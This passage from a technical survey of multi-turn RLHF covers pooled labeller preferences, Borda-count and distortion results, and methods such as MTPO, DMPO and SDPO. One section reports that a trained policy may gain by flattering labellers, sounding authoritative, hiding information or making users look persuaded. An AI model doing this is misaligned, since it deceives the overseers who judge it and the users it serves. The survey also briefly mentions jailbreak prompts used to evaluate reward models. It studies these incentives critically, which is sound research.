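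Carroll and colleagues present the three conditions as sufficient but don't prove them necessary. They call their proof informal and say that the cases are not exhaustive. Some violations are harmless. For example, if two groups of people disagree only about jokes, blending their preferences does no damage in conversations without jokes. The proof also assumes for simplicity that people assign each step a numerical reward. Labellers usually compare replies instead, which leaves $c(x)$, the general level of scores in a conversation, undetermined. So a reward model could satisfy user-distinguishability and still produce scores that are unsuitable for adding up over turns.

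When the conditions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect the learned reward to mix people and states of mind arbitrarily. Training on this mixture can still encourage the model to influence users, as training on any fixed reward function can. Mixing therefore doesn't make a long horizon safer, and it makes the incentives harder to predict.

### A pooled reward over one turn and over many

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two groups of users want different things from a reply.

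| Share of users | Value of reply A | Value of reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 |

If each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the larger group picks A with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73.1%, and someone in the smaller group does so with probability $\sigma(-3)$, about 4.7%. Developers who pool the comparisons see A win

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526$$

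of the time. Fitting one reward function to this gives A a lead of $\ln(0.526/0.474) = 0.104$, so training favours A. Yet A has a mean value of 0.7 and B has a mean value of 0.9. The lead of 0.104 doesn't describe any actual user either, since one group prefers A by a full point and the other prefers B by three.

Now suppose that each user stays for $H$ turns and that every turn calls for a reply of type A or type B. The model can spend the first turn asking which type the user wants. That turn is worth 0 to everyone, but afterwards the model can give each group its preferred reply, for an average of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 = 1.6$ per turn.

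| Turns | Always A | Always B | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 14.4 |

Asking beats always giving B when $1.6(H-1) > 0.9H$, which is true from three turns on. But a pooled reward that does not depend on the user's answer still scores A 0.104 above B. The answer changes neither the best reply nor its score, so asking has no value in training at any horizon. This removes one of the main benefits of a longer horizon, that the model can learn about the user early and use that knowledge later. Over ten turns, the policy trained on the pooled reward averages a total of 7, when 14.4 was possible.

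There is a way out, because the user's answer becomes part of the conversation and the reward model reads the conversation. If the feedback includes chats in which users say what they want and then rate replies accordingly, the reward model can learn to score A higher after one answer and B higher after the other. Users who looked identical on the first turn would be distinguishable from the second. So the policy can partly bring about user-distinguishability by asking, provided that the reward model learned from conversations in which someone asked. (The totals also assume that scores for different users start from a common zero, which comparisons between single replies can't supply.)

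### Pooling as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem under the name of hidden context. They use the term for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following. Their main theorem states that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks the alternatives by their Borda count:

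$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies and $p(a,b)$ is the proportion of feedback that prefers $a$ to $b$. The Borda count is a reply's average chance of winning a comparison. It is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points according to how many rivals each voter ranks below them.

The theorem assumes a finite set of alternatives, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The result covers only the ranking of replies, whereas RLHF with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are.

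The paper's second formula for this ranking converts the value each person places on a reply to a percentile among all the replies. The Borda count is the average of these percentiles, so very strong likes and dislikes tend to lose weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a university admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Giving strong preferences less weight can also be useful, as the paper points out, because a system that caters to a small group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

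Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across replies, and the shape of their distribution meets a mild condition. Labellers' careless slips could meet these conditions, but systematic disagreement usually doesn't. In the 70/30 illustration, the users who care least for A are the ones who want B, and opinions of B vary more, so the deviations are neither independent nor identically distributed.

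The ranking can also depend on which replies the developers compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the Borda result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this version, some replies can appear in the dataset more often than others, and the Borda count weights each opponent by how often it appears. In one example, one type of user values three replies at 6, 1 and 4, and a second, equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second reply has the highest average. If the third reply's share of the dataset rises from 2% to 4% while the users' values stay the same, the reply that DPO ranks highest changes from the second to the first.

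To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated the values behind the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of options under comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top choice for 136. The changes usually didn't have to be large. Conversations complicate this further because the replies available for comparison at later turns depend on the model that produced the earlier ones.

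Voting rules also give people reasons to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that labellers have such reasons too. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries narrowly win the Borda count, though long and short ones both have a higher average value. The people who love long summaries choose them about 95% of the time against medium ones and 98% against short ones. If they exaggerated by choosing them every time, long summaries would win.

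### A reward model that outputs a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a distribution of scores. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen reply exceeds one drawn for the rejected reply. The width of a distribution is meant to represent disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

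They tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. If developers mix the two halves without marking them, the criterion becomes hidden context. They measured $r^2$, the proportion of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower $r^2$ for the mixture revealed the mixing, even though the data did not mark it.

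They also used jailbreak prompts, which people design to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and checked whether the reward model scored a harmful reply to each one above a safe reply. "Cautious" scoring in the table uses the 0.01 quantile, a very low point in the distribution, so a reply scores well only if it looks acceptable by nearly every standard in the data.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
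|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since without it both new models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks. The figures measure how reward models score replies, not how chatbots trained on them behave. The hidden context was also a choice between two sets of instructions, which are more clearly separated than users are. A wide distribution for reply B would warn developers that users disagree about it, but a longer conversation also requires knowing which kind of user the model is talking to, and the distribution wouldn't show that.

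### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Even a better fitting method can't, in general, recover the average value from pooled data, as the 70/30 illustration shows. Suppose that every user in a different population prefers A by 0.104 points. Each of them picks A 52.6% of the time, so the pooled data look exactly the same as before. But the better reply on average is A in this population and B in the original. A method that receives only anonymous comparisons can't be right in both cases, however many comparisons it gets.

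Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of how people choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) starts from the data and examines which underlying explanations are compatible with a given set of choice frequencies.

Developers can tell the two populations apart if they know which labels came from the same person, even if they don't know who that person is. Suppose that each user compares A and B twice, and that the two choices are independent given the user's tastes. In the population where everyone agrees, 27.7% of users pick A both times. In the 70/30 population, 37.5% do, because most users have a definite preference and tend to repeat it.

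Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much the gap between two replies varies from user to user, and correct DPO for it. The correction moved the trained policy closer to the best one in a small synthetic test, but it is approximate. In the 70/30 illustration it would still rank A first, because it uses the spread of users' preferences and ignores how lopsided they are.

They can do better by keeping only the unanimous labels, if every type of user labels every comparison and the types are equally common. Suppose one type prefers A by one point and the other prefers B by three. The chance that both choose B is $e^{3-1}$, or about 7.4, times the chance that both choose A. The logarithm of that ratio is 2, the sum of the two gaps in B's favour, so the unanimous choices reveal the average gap. But this method wastes all the other labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with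 more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind can find the best policy reliably only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. Pooling the users' labels therefore lowered agreement only modestly in this test, but the preferences were artificial and concerned only length. They suggest that fitting a reward model to each type of user and averaging the results may be more practical when developers can identify the types.

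Other work supports this conclusion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying labellers' hidden types requires rankings of three or more replies, rather than comparisons between two. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that developers can steer RLHF to any weighted average of the labellers' preferences if they can weight each labeller's choices separately for each question, and that they mostly lose this ability when the labels are anonymous.

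### How much pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a quantity called distortion. It is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always does as well as possible. In the 70/30 illustration, which is just one population, the ratio for a single turn is $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.29.

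In their model, each user values replies between 0 and 1, and a number $b$ controls how reliably users choose the reply they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

At $b = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method delivers only about 40% of the available value. The bound rises as people choose more reliably because someone who nearly always picks the better reply reveals which reply is better but very little about how much better it is.

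When $b$ is large, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least roughly twice this minimum. It can grow exponentially with $b$ when the policy has to stay close to a reference model, as it does in practice. If the two replies in each comparison are not sampled independently, $b$ no longer limits the distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, comes close to the minimum in all these settings. It treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for writing the reply that people prefer, and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the same guarantee for training with a KL penalty, measured against the best policy that stays as close to the reference model.

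Nash learning doesn't help in the 70/30 illustration. It also chooses A, because A wins 52.6% of comparisons with B. Its guarantee also covers only the population average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups and looks for a way to satisfy several overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could mean solving up to $2^K$ problems, with less data for each.

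Gölz and colleagues analyse one conversation state at a time, so their bounds leave out the loss from a question that the model never asks. In the illustration, that loss is larger than the loss from choosing the wrong reply. Over ten turns, the best total is 14.4 and the pooled policy's total is 7, a ratio of about 2.06, compared with 1.29 for one turn. As the conversation gets longer, the ratio approaches $1.6/0.7$, or about 2.29. The formal advantage of assuming a single labeller is that many comparisons from one person would let the Bradley-Terry fit recover that person's values up to a constant, and the distortion would be 1.

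### Labellers who were not in the conversation

Professional labellers usually judge conversations that they took no part in. The transcript may contain a lot of information about the user but little about the labeller, so it can't identify the cognitive state behind the feedback. For this case Carroll and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that every labeller starts each task in the same cognitive state, perhaps because they all follow the same guidelines. Under this assumption, each labeller forms an opinion while reading and judges from the state they have reached at the end. Reinforcement learning can still find the policy that scores best on average, because it receives the reward even though it can't observe the labeller's cognitive state.

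How plausible this is depends on the subject. Good guidelines may lead labellers to judge factual accuracy in much the same way, but are less likely to do so for humour or politics. Where labellers start from different standards, the reward model still blends those standards.

Guidelines can also determine whether a clarifying question is useful. Suppose the user in the illustration has asked for replies of type B. If labellers follow their own tastes, the pooled data still favour A. If they follow guidelines that require them to judge by what the user asked for, they will choose B, and the reward model can learn this from the transcript without identifying any labeller. So a clarifying question can be useful without user-distinguishability with respect to the labeller, which Claim 2 requires.

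The policy now has a direct incentive to influence the labeller. It can't affect the labeller's mood before the task begins, but everything in the transcript can affect the verdict. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative manner and hiding information as ways a model might win a labeller's approval. The policy may still have an incentive to influence users too. If a labeller takes a grateful or persuaded user as a sign of good service, the policy gains by making users appear that way. Carroll and colleagues raise the general possibility that incentives to influence labellers could turn into incentives to influence the people in the conversations, but leave it to future work.

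### When one standard for everyone is wanted

Blending preferences is sometimes reasonable. Shirali and colleagues point out that developers need a single policy when they can't observe a user's type, and that they may prefer one when a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a developer who wants every user to see the same warning about a drug doesn't need a reward model that learns which users dislike warnings. Telling users apart also allows a policy to treat the most vulnerable users differently. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) goes further, arguing that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' utilities, which makes the average the proper target.

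On this view, the problem is that developers don't deliberately choose a rule for combining preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule. Developers who pool comparisons are using something close to the Borda count, usually without having chosen it. The Borda count can fail to pick a reply that would beat every other reply head to head, which many people would consider a serious defect in a voting rule. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question.

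Comparison data limit that choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with or without an added constant, gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary features of the fit. For example, maximising the worst-off group's reward would depend on the overall level of each group's scores, which comparisons don't determine.

The average also has a weakness, since it assumes that a point means the same to different people. The Bradley-Terry model infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. The smaller group in the illustration gets its 3 points by picking B about 95% of the time, but more careful people could pick B just as often without caring more. If both groups cared equally, with a value of 1 for the preferred reply, A would have the higher average, 0.7 against 0.3.

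But using one policy for everyone doesn't require using one reward function for everyone. Suppose the developers in the illustration replace the pooled reward with the correct averages, 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B. The policy switches to B and earns 9 over ten turns. It still never asks what the user wants, because the averages stay the same whatever the user answers. If the developers instead add up each user's own rewards over the whole conversation and then average across users, asking first earns the most, 14.4. Asking first is also a single policy, and this average gives every user equal weight, but the developers can't calculate it without knowing how each kind of user would rate the replies.

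## Training experiments that compare whole conversations

Most experiments with multi-step RLHF avoid the problem of differing users by using a single judge, usually a language model. In one group of experiments, the judge reads two finished conversations and picks the better one. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce conversations like the chosen one.

### What a finished conversation adds

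A labeller who compares two finished chats can see what each reply led to instead of having to guess. The comparison also covers more of the policy's choices, because two chats with the same opening can differ from the first reply onwards. Comparing two replies to the same message can't show whether the chat should have reached that message.

Comparing whole conversations also stops the policy from exploiting the general level of scores, $c(x)$, which turn-by-turn comparisons leave undetermined. If developers fit a reward model to pairs of finished conversations that share an opening, the undetermined level depends only on that opening, which the policy doesn't choose.

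Comparing whole conversations makes credit assignment harder. One choice between two ten-turn conversations provides at most one bit of information about twenty replies. The losing conversation may contain nine good replies and one bad one, and the winner may have won because the simulated user happened to be more cooperative. Averaging out these accidents takes more data. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same difficulty in sales dialogues, where nobody knows until the end whether the customer will buy.

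### How Multi-turn Preference Optimization works

Lang and colleagues at Google introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) in 2024. They model a conversation as a contextual decision process that starts from an opening $c$, such as the topic of a lesson, and runs for $H$ turns. As before, $x_t$ is the conversation so far and $y_t$ is the reply. The policy gets feedback only at the end, from a preference model $P(x_H \succ x'_H \mid c)$, which gives the probability that one finished conversation is preferred to another with the same opening.

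Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the average of this probability when policy $\pi$ produces one conversation and $\pi'$ produces the other. MTPO looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The objective extends one-turn Nash learning to whole conversations and doesn't require a score for each conversation, which matters if preferences are circular. For example, a judge might tend to prefer lively lessons to thorough ones, thorough lessons to short ones, and short lessons to lively ones. No set of scores can reproduce those choices, but an equilibrium still exists and may mix the three styles. Lang and colleagues also add the usual KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique.

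To improve individual replies, MTPO needs to know how each one affects the final comparison. Its Q-value is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_H\succ\pi')-\beta\sum_{s=t}^{H-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_s)\big)\,\Big|\,x_t,y_t\Big]$$

In MTPO, the policy $\pi$ continues from the current point in the conversation, but its opponent $\pi'$ starts again from the opening. Suppose a teacher has upset an anxious student by lecturing, and can now apologise or keep lecturing. In invented numbers, apologising might beat lecturing 90% of the time when both start from this point, but the conversation with the apology might beat only 30% of the complete conversations that the same teacher produces from the opening. A turn-by-turn comparison uses the 90% and treats the apology as a success. MTPO uses the 30%, so training also discourages the earlier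 lecture.

A lemma in the paper shows that the difference between two policies' overall results breaks down into differences at individual turns, measured with this Q-value. The algorithm can therefore improve the whole policy by improving each reply separately. In round $k$ it plays against itself and updates the policy by

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta\eta_k}\;\pi_k(y\mid x)^{1-\beta\eta_k}\;e^{\eta_k Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(x,y)}$$

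where $\eta_k$ is the step size. This is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits how far each step moves. If two replies are equally likely under both the current policy and the reference model, and their Q-values differ by 0.2, a step size of 1 makes the better one about 22% more likely than the other. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the old one and pull it towards the reference model.

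With step sizes $\eta_k = 2/(\beta(k+2))$, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\frac{32HB^2}{\beta^2(k+1)}$$

where the divergence covers whole conversations and $B$ bounds the size of the Q-values. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The proof shows that each update removes a fraction of the remaining distance to the equilibrium and adds an error proportional to the square of the step size. A further term compares the current policy's result against itself, which is exactly one half, with the equilibrium policy's result against it, which is at least one half. This term therefore can't push the policy away from the equilibrium.

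The theorem assumes exact Q-values and a separate table entry for every possible conversation. $B$ can also grow with the number of turns and with $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the smallest probability the reference model gives to any possible reply. For a language model, $p$ is extremely small. The theorem shows that the method has the right target, but it doesn't predict how long training a real model will take.

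For language models, the team samples two conversations per opening from the current policy and uses a previously trained preference model to judge which is better. A second network estimates one value per turn. The implementation leaves out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one and relies for stability on the term that keeps it close to the reference model. In a variant called MTPO-τ, the policy that plays against itself is a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

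Lang and colleagues also build a multi-turn version of ordinary RLHF. They fit a Bradley-Terry reward $r(x_H)$ to the same kind of comparisons and use it in the Q-value instead of the probability of beating an opponent. The optimisation is otherwise identical, but the RLHF version maximises a fixed reward learned from the starting policy's conversations, while MTPO keeps comparing the policy with its own latest version.

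### Teaching a simulated student

The main experiment, Education Dialogue, trains a language model to act as a teacher and explain a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War. Gemini Ultra, then Google's most capable language model, wrote example lessons. Each student prefers one way of learning, for instance discussion or hands-on activities, and may become rude or anxious if the teacher uses another. The teacher doesn't know the preference in advance. Lang and colleagues trained two smaller T5 models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and one to play the student.

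Gemini Ultra also judged pairs of finished lessons according to a short written constitution. The criteria were that the teacher explains clearly and enthusiastically and encourages questions, and that the student feels comfortable asking them. The instructions describe these as qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", so a high score doesn't mean that the student learned more.

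The single-turn baselines use the same judge in two ways. In one, called "single-turn RLHF" in the table, the judge is given two possible replies and predicts which will lead to a better lesson, and the model is trained on those predictions. In the other, the researchers continue the lesson from each reply and the judge compares the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the method named first. Gemini Ultra judged the main candidates. Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model whose verdicts correlate with Gemini's, judged a wider set of comparisons.

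| Comparison | Flan-T5 judge | Gemini judge, 770M-parameter teacher | Gemini judge, 3B-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF vs single-turn RLHF | 60.1% | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ vs single-turn RLHF | 64.6% | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ vs multi-turn RLHF | 58.8% | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO-τ vs starting model | 90.7% | 91.4% | 95.9% |

(The range of 93–95% reflects an inconsistency in the published table, whose two entries for that pair add up to 102%.)

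With the smaller teacher, moving from single-turn to multi-turn RLHF gives only a modest advantage, as judged by Gemini. Most of MTPO-τ's lead with that teacher seems to come from replacing the fixed reward with direct comparisons. With the larger teacher, both changes matter a lot.

The baseline that continues each lesson to the end has labels containing real information about later turns. Under RLHF, it still does no better than the baseline trained on predictions, which wins 51.5% of their comparisons. Multi-turn RLHF beats the baseline that continues lessons 59.2% of the time, and MTPO-τ beats it 63.4% of the time. Labels that take later turns into account therefore weren't enough by themselves to produce the multi-turn methods' gain. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated during training because they reflect how the original teacher would have continued. A judgment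 of a finished lesson avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what any policy would do next.

The Flan-T5 results also show why a single score per method can mislead. Single-turn RLHF beats the starting model 83.6% of the time and multi-turn RLHF beats it 78.8% of the time, yet multi-turn RLHF wins 60.1% of direct comparisons between the two. If each method had one Bradley-Terry score, the first two figures would imply that multi-turn RLHF wins about 42% of those comparisons. A developer who compared each method only with the starting model would have wrongly chosen single-turn RLHF.

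No human judged any of these lessons. Lang and colleagues say that the target was Gemini's preference, and they call the work a proof of concept with relatively small models. The figures reflect the state of the field in 2024 and don't show how much a current model would gain.

### Selling a car

The Car Dealer experiment uses an environment from the LMRL-Gym benchmark. One T5 model plays a dealer and another plays a customer. The dealer's reward is the sale price, which a Flan-T5 model extracts from the conversation. For the methods that learn from comparisons, the researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the prices of two conversations into a preference. They can then compare learning from preferences with learning from the true reward.

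Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the price reached an average reward of 58.4, while MTPO, which received only preferences calculated from the price, reached 57.1. Lang and colleagues describe the two as equally good, although the 95% confidence intervals of ±0.3 and ±0.2 don't overlap. In a more realistic test, the algorithms first had to learn a reward or preference model from data, and RLHF reached 53.2 and MTPO 58.6. MTPO's higher score is surprising because the data came from the Bradley-Terry formula that RLHF assumes. The researchers suggest that a preference model may generalise better because it depends less on which policy produced the conversations.

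The experiment shows that a policy can learn to bargain over multiple turns from judgments of finished conversations, but every increase in reward comes from the customer paying more.

### One judge and a mixed population

Education Dialogue has many kinds of student but only one judge, with one constitution. It therefore meets the single-labeller assumption, at least if the judge applies the constitution consistently. The teacher has to discover what a student likes, but there are no disagreements between judges for the reward model to handle. Car Dealer uses a price instead of a judge's opinion. Neither experiment tests multi-step RLHF on feedback from a mixed population.

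The difficulty remains with an equilibrium objective. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the single-turn work that MTPO builds on, interprets the preference model as the probability that "a randomly chosen human" prefers one reply to another, and that probability already pools different people's preferences.

The earlier 70/30 illustration shows what this could mean for whole conversations. Suppose each user compares two ten-turn conversations by their total value to that user. Always giving reply A is worth 10 to someone in the larger group, and asking first is worth 9, so under the Bradley-Terry model they choose asking about 27% of the time. For someone in the smaller group the totals are 0 and 27, and they practically always choose asking. Overall, asking first wins

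$$0.7\times0.269+0.3\times1\approx0.488$$

of the comparisons and narrowly loses, even though its average value is 14.4 against 7. Longer conversations don't change this, because the larger group always loses exactly one point by being asked. Comparing whole conversations does make the question visible to training, which the pooled turn-by-turn reward didn't. But the majority can still outvote a large benefit to the minority.

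*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players and claims to capture differences between people better. It supports this with higher scores on benchmarks for instruction following, preference alignment and reasoning, but this evidence is indirect at best, since a method can do well on average without serving each group of users better.

### Feedback at every turn

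Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, argue that feedback on the final state alone wastes information about the steps before it. In their game, two policies start from the same prompt and hold separate conversations. After each turn $h$, a judge compares the two conversations so far, and the reward is the sum of the win probabilities:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}P\big([s_h,a_h]\succ[s'_h,a'_h]\big)\Big]$$

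Here $s_h$ is one policy's conversation before its reply $a_h$, and the primes mark the other policy's conversation. If two conversations end up equally good, this objective favours the one that was better early on.

The paper offers two algorithms, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO) and Optimistic MPO (OMPO). MPO is similar to MTPO but uses the new reward. OMPO also adjusts for the opponent's expected change by counting the current reward twice and subtracting the previous one. The number of updates needed to get within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium is proportional to $1/\epsilon$ for OMPO and $1/\epsilon^2$ for MPO. In ten random grid worlds where the researchers could calculate everything exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000.

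To save computation, the version for language models replaces the theory's long-horizon Q-value with a judgement of the next reply. Wu and colleagues sample five replies at each turn and compare only the conversations up to and including those replies. PairRM, a small ready-made model for comparing answers, supplied the training judgements, and GPT-4o mini graded the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 6.22, the strongest baseline 6.58, MPO 6.74 and OMPO 6.78.

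In an ablation, MPO scored 6.63 after one round of training with judgements of the next reply and 6.46 with judgements of the finished conversation. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to benchmark chats in which one question has little to do with the last. If a reply has no effect on the later turns, those turns only add noise to its evaluation. The whole-conversation version did better on general reasoning (5.54 against 5.26) and on correcting itself after feedback (4.36 against 4.21), where turns build on each other. These differences are small, and the next-reply version did better on asking for clarification, so the pattern is only suggestive.

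Wu and colleagues justify their game partly by noting that preferences averaged over a population can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Their experiments again use one fixed judge for training and one for grading, so they don't test that case.

### Learning directly from pairs of conversations

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the winning reply more likely and the losing one less likely. It can't be extended to conversations just by adding up the same quantities over all the replies. The earlier formula for the best one-step policy contains a term $V(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two replies to the same prompt. Two conversations pass through different states after the first turn, so their $V$ terms differ and don't cancel.

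Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the KL penalty to get around this. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action, instead of changes in its choices at each state. A single constant then takes the place of $V(x)$ in every state. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same device. The constant still appears once per turn, so it cancels only if both conversations have the same length. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's total by a factor that depends on its length, and the resulting loss gives a reply at turn $t$ of $T$ the weight

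$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With ten turns and $\gamma=0.9$, the first reply has a weight of 1, the sixth about 0.37 and the last about 0.06. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the method becomes one-turn DPO. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no loss of this kind can optimise the multi-turn objective exactly, but they call DMPO a good approximation. They tested it on shopping, science and household tasks with automatic scoring, not on conversations with people.

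Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, bring these methods to dialogue and raise two practical objections. Training on a whole losing conversation also punishes its good replies. And if the researchers sample the winning conversation from scratch, it may have won because the other speaker behaved differently. Their alternative, segment-level DPO, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o finds a turn in a poor conversation where the agent made an important mistake.
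2. The agent continues the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best continuation becomes the winner if it improves on the original.
3. GPT-4o picks the part of the winner that made the difference.
4. The training compares that segment with one of equal length from the original conversation.

When the lengths are equal, the constant cancels without further adjustment. Ma and colleagues tested the method on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals negotiate, compete or cooperate. GPT-4o scored each conversation for how fully the agent achieved its goal (0 to 10) and for its relationship with the other speaker (−5 to 5). The table shows the average of both scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across three conversation partners.

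| Training after imitating GPT-4-turbo | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.16 |
| DPO | One turn | 5.34 |
| DMPO | Whole conversation | 5.43 |
| ETO, an earlier adaptation of DPO | Whole conversation | 5.45 |
| SDPO | Segment | 5.63 |

Training on comparisons of whole conversations scored about 0.1 higher than training on single turns, and choosing segments added almost 0.2 more. This fits the idea that later turns contain useful information that whole-conversation training uses inefficiently. But each figure comes from one test run, and part of the advantage depends on the agent talking to a copy of itself. SDPO's goal score was 0.61 points above DPO's in that setting, but 0.33 above with GPT-4o as the partner and 0.21 above with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o also found the mistakes, chose the segments and graded the test, so the scores would overstate the quality of an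 agent that fit GPT-4o's particular preferences. However, Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o's scores on these two measures closely match human ratings.

### Better partners and finer feedback

Papers from 2025 and 2026 focus more on the simulated user. *DIAL* (2025) argues that multi-turn training depends heavily on how realistic this user is. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) trains its simulator on several tasks at once so that its comments sound like a real user's and match the item the user wants. In *TO-GATE* (2025), a model tries different sequences of clarifying questions on a role-playing user and learns from the better ones with a DPO-based loss.

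Other changes address the drawbacks of waiting for a conversation to end. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) criticises methods that must finish a conversation before assessing any of its turns, and that find good replies only by sampling from the model being trained. It deliberately generates better replies instead. Its simulated users have personalities that GPT-4o infers from real reviews, which makes the users more varied. REFUEL, another approach to credit assignment, estimates how much future reward each reply leads to.

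*MIMESIS* (2026) combines training on whole conversations with feedback on single replies. The agent holds a group of complete conversations on the same task with a simulator that stays fixed during training. GRPO rates each result relative to the others in the group and gives each of the agent's turns a separate advantage. The simulator also produces private thoughts and reactions, which the system turns into coaching notes on particular replies. The agent learns from these notes during training but sees only the public conversation when it talks to the user. The notes may show which reply went wrong, but they come from the same simulator, so any mistake in how it models people affects both the conversation and the coaching.

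## Training experiments that estimate the later value of each turn

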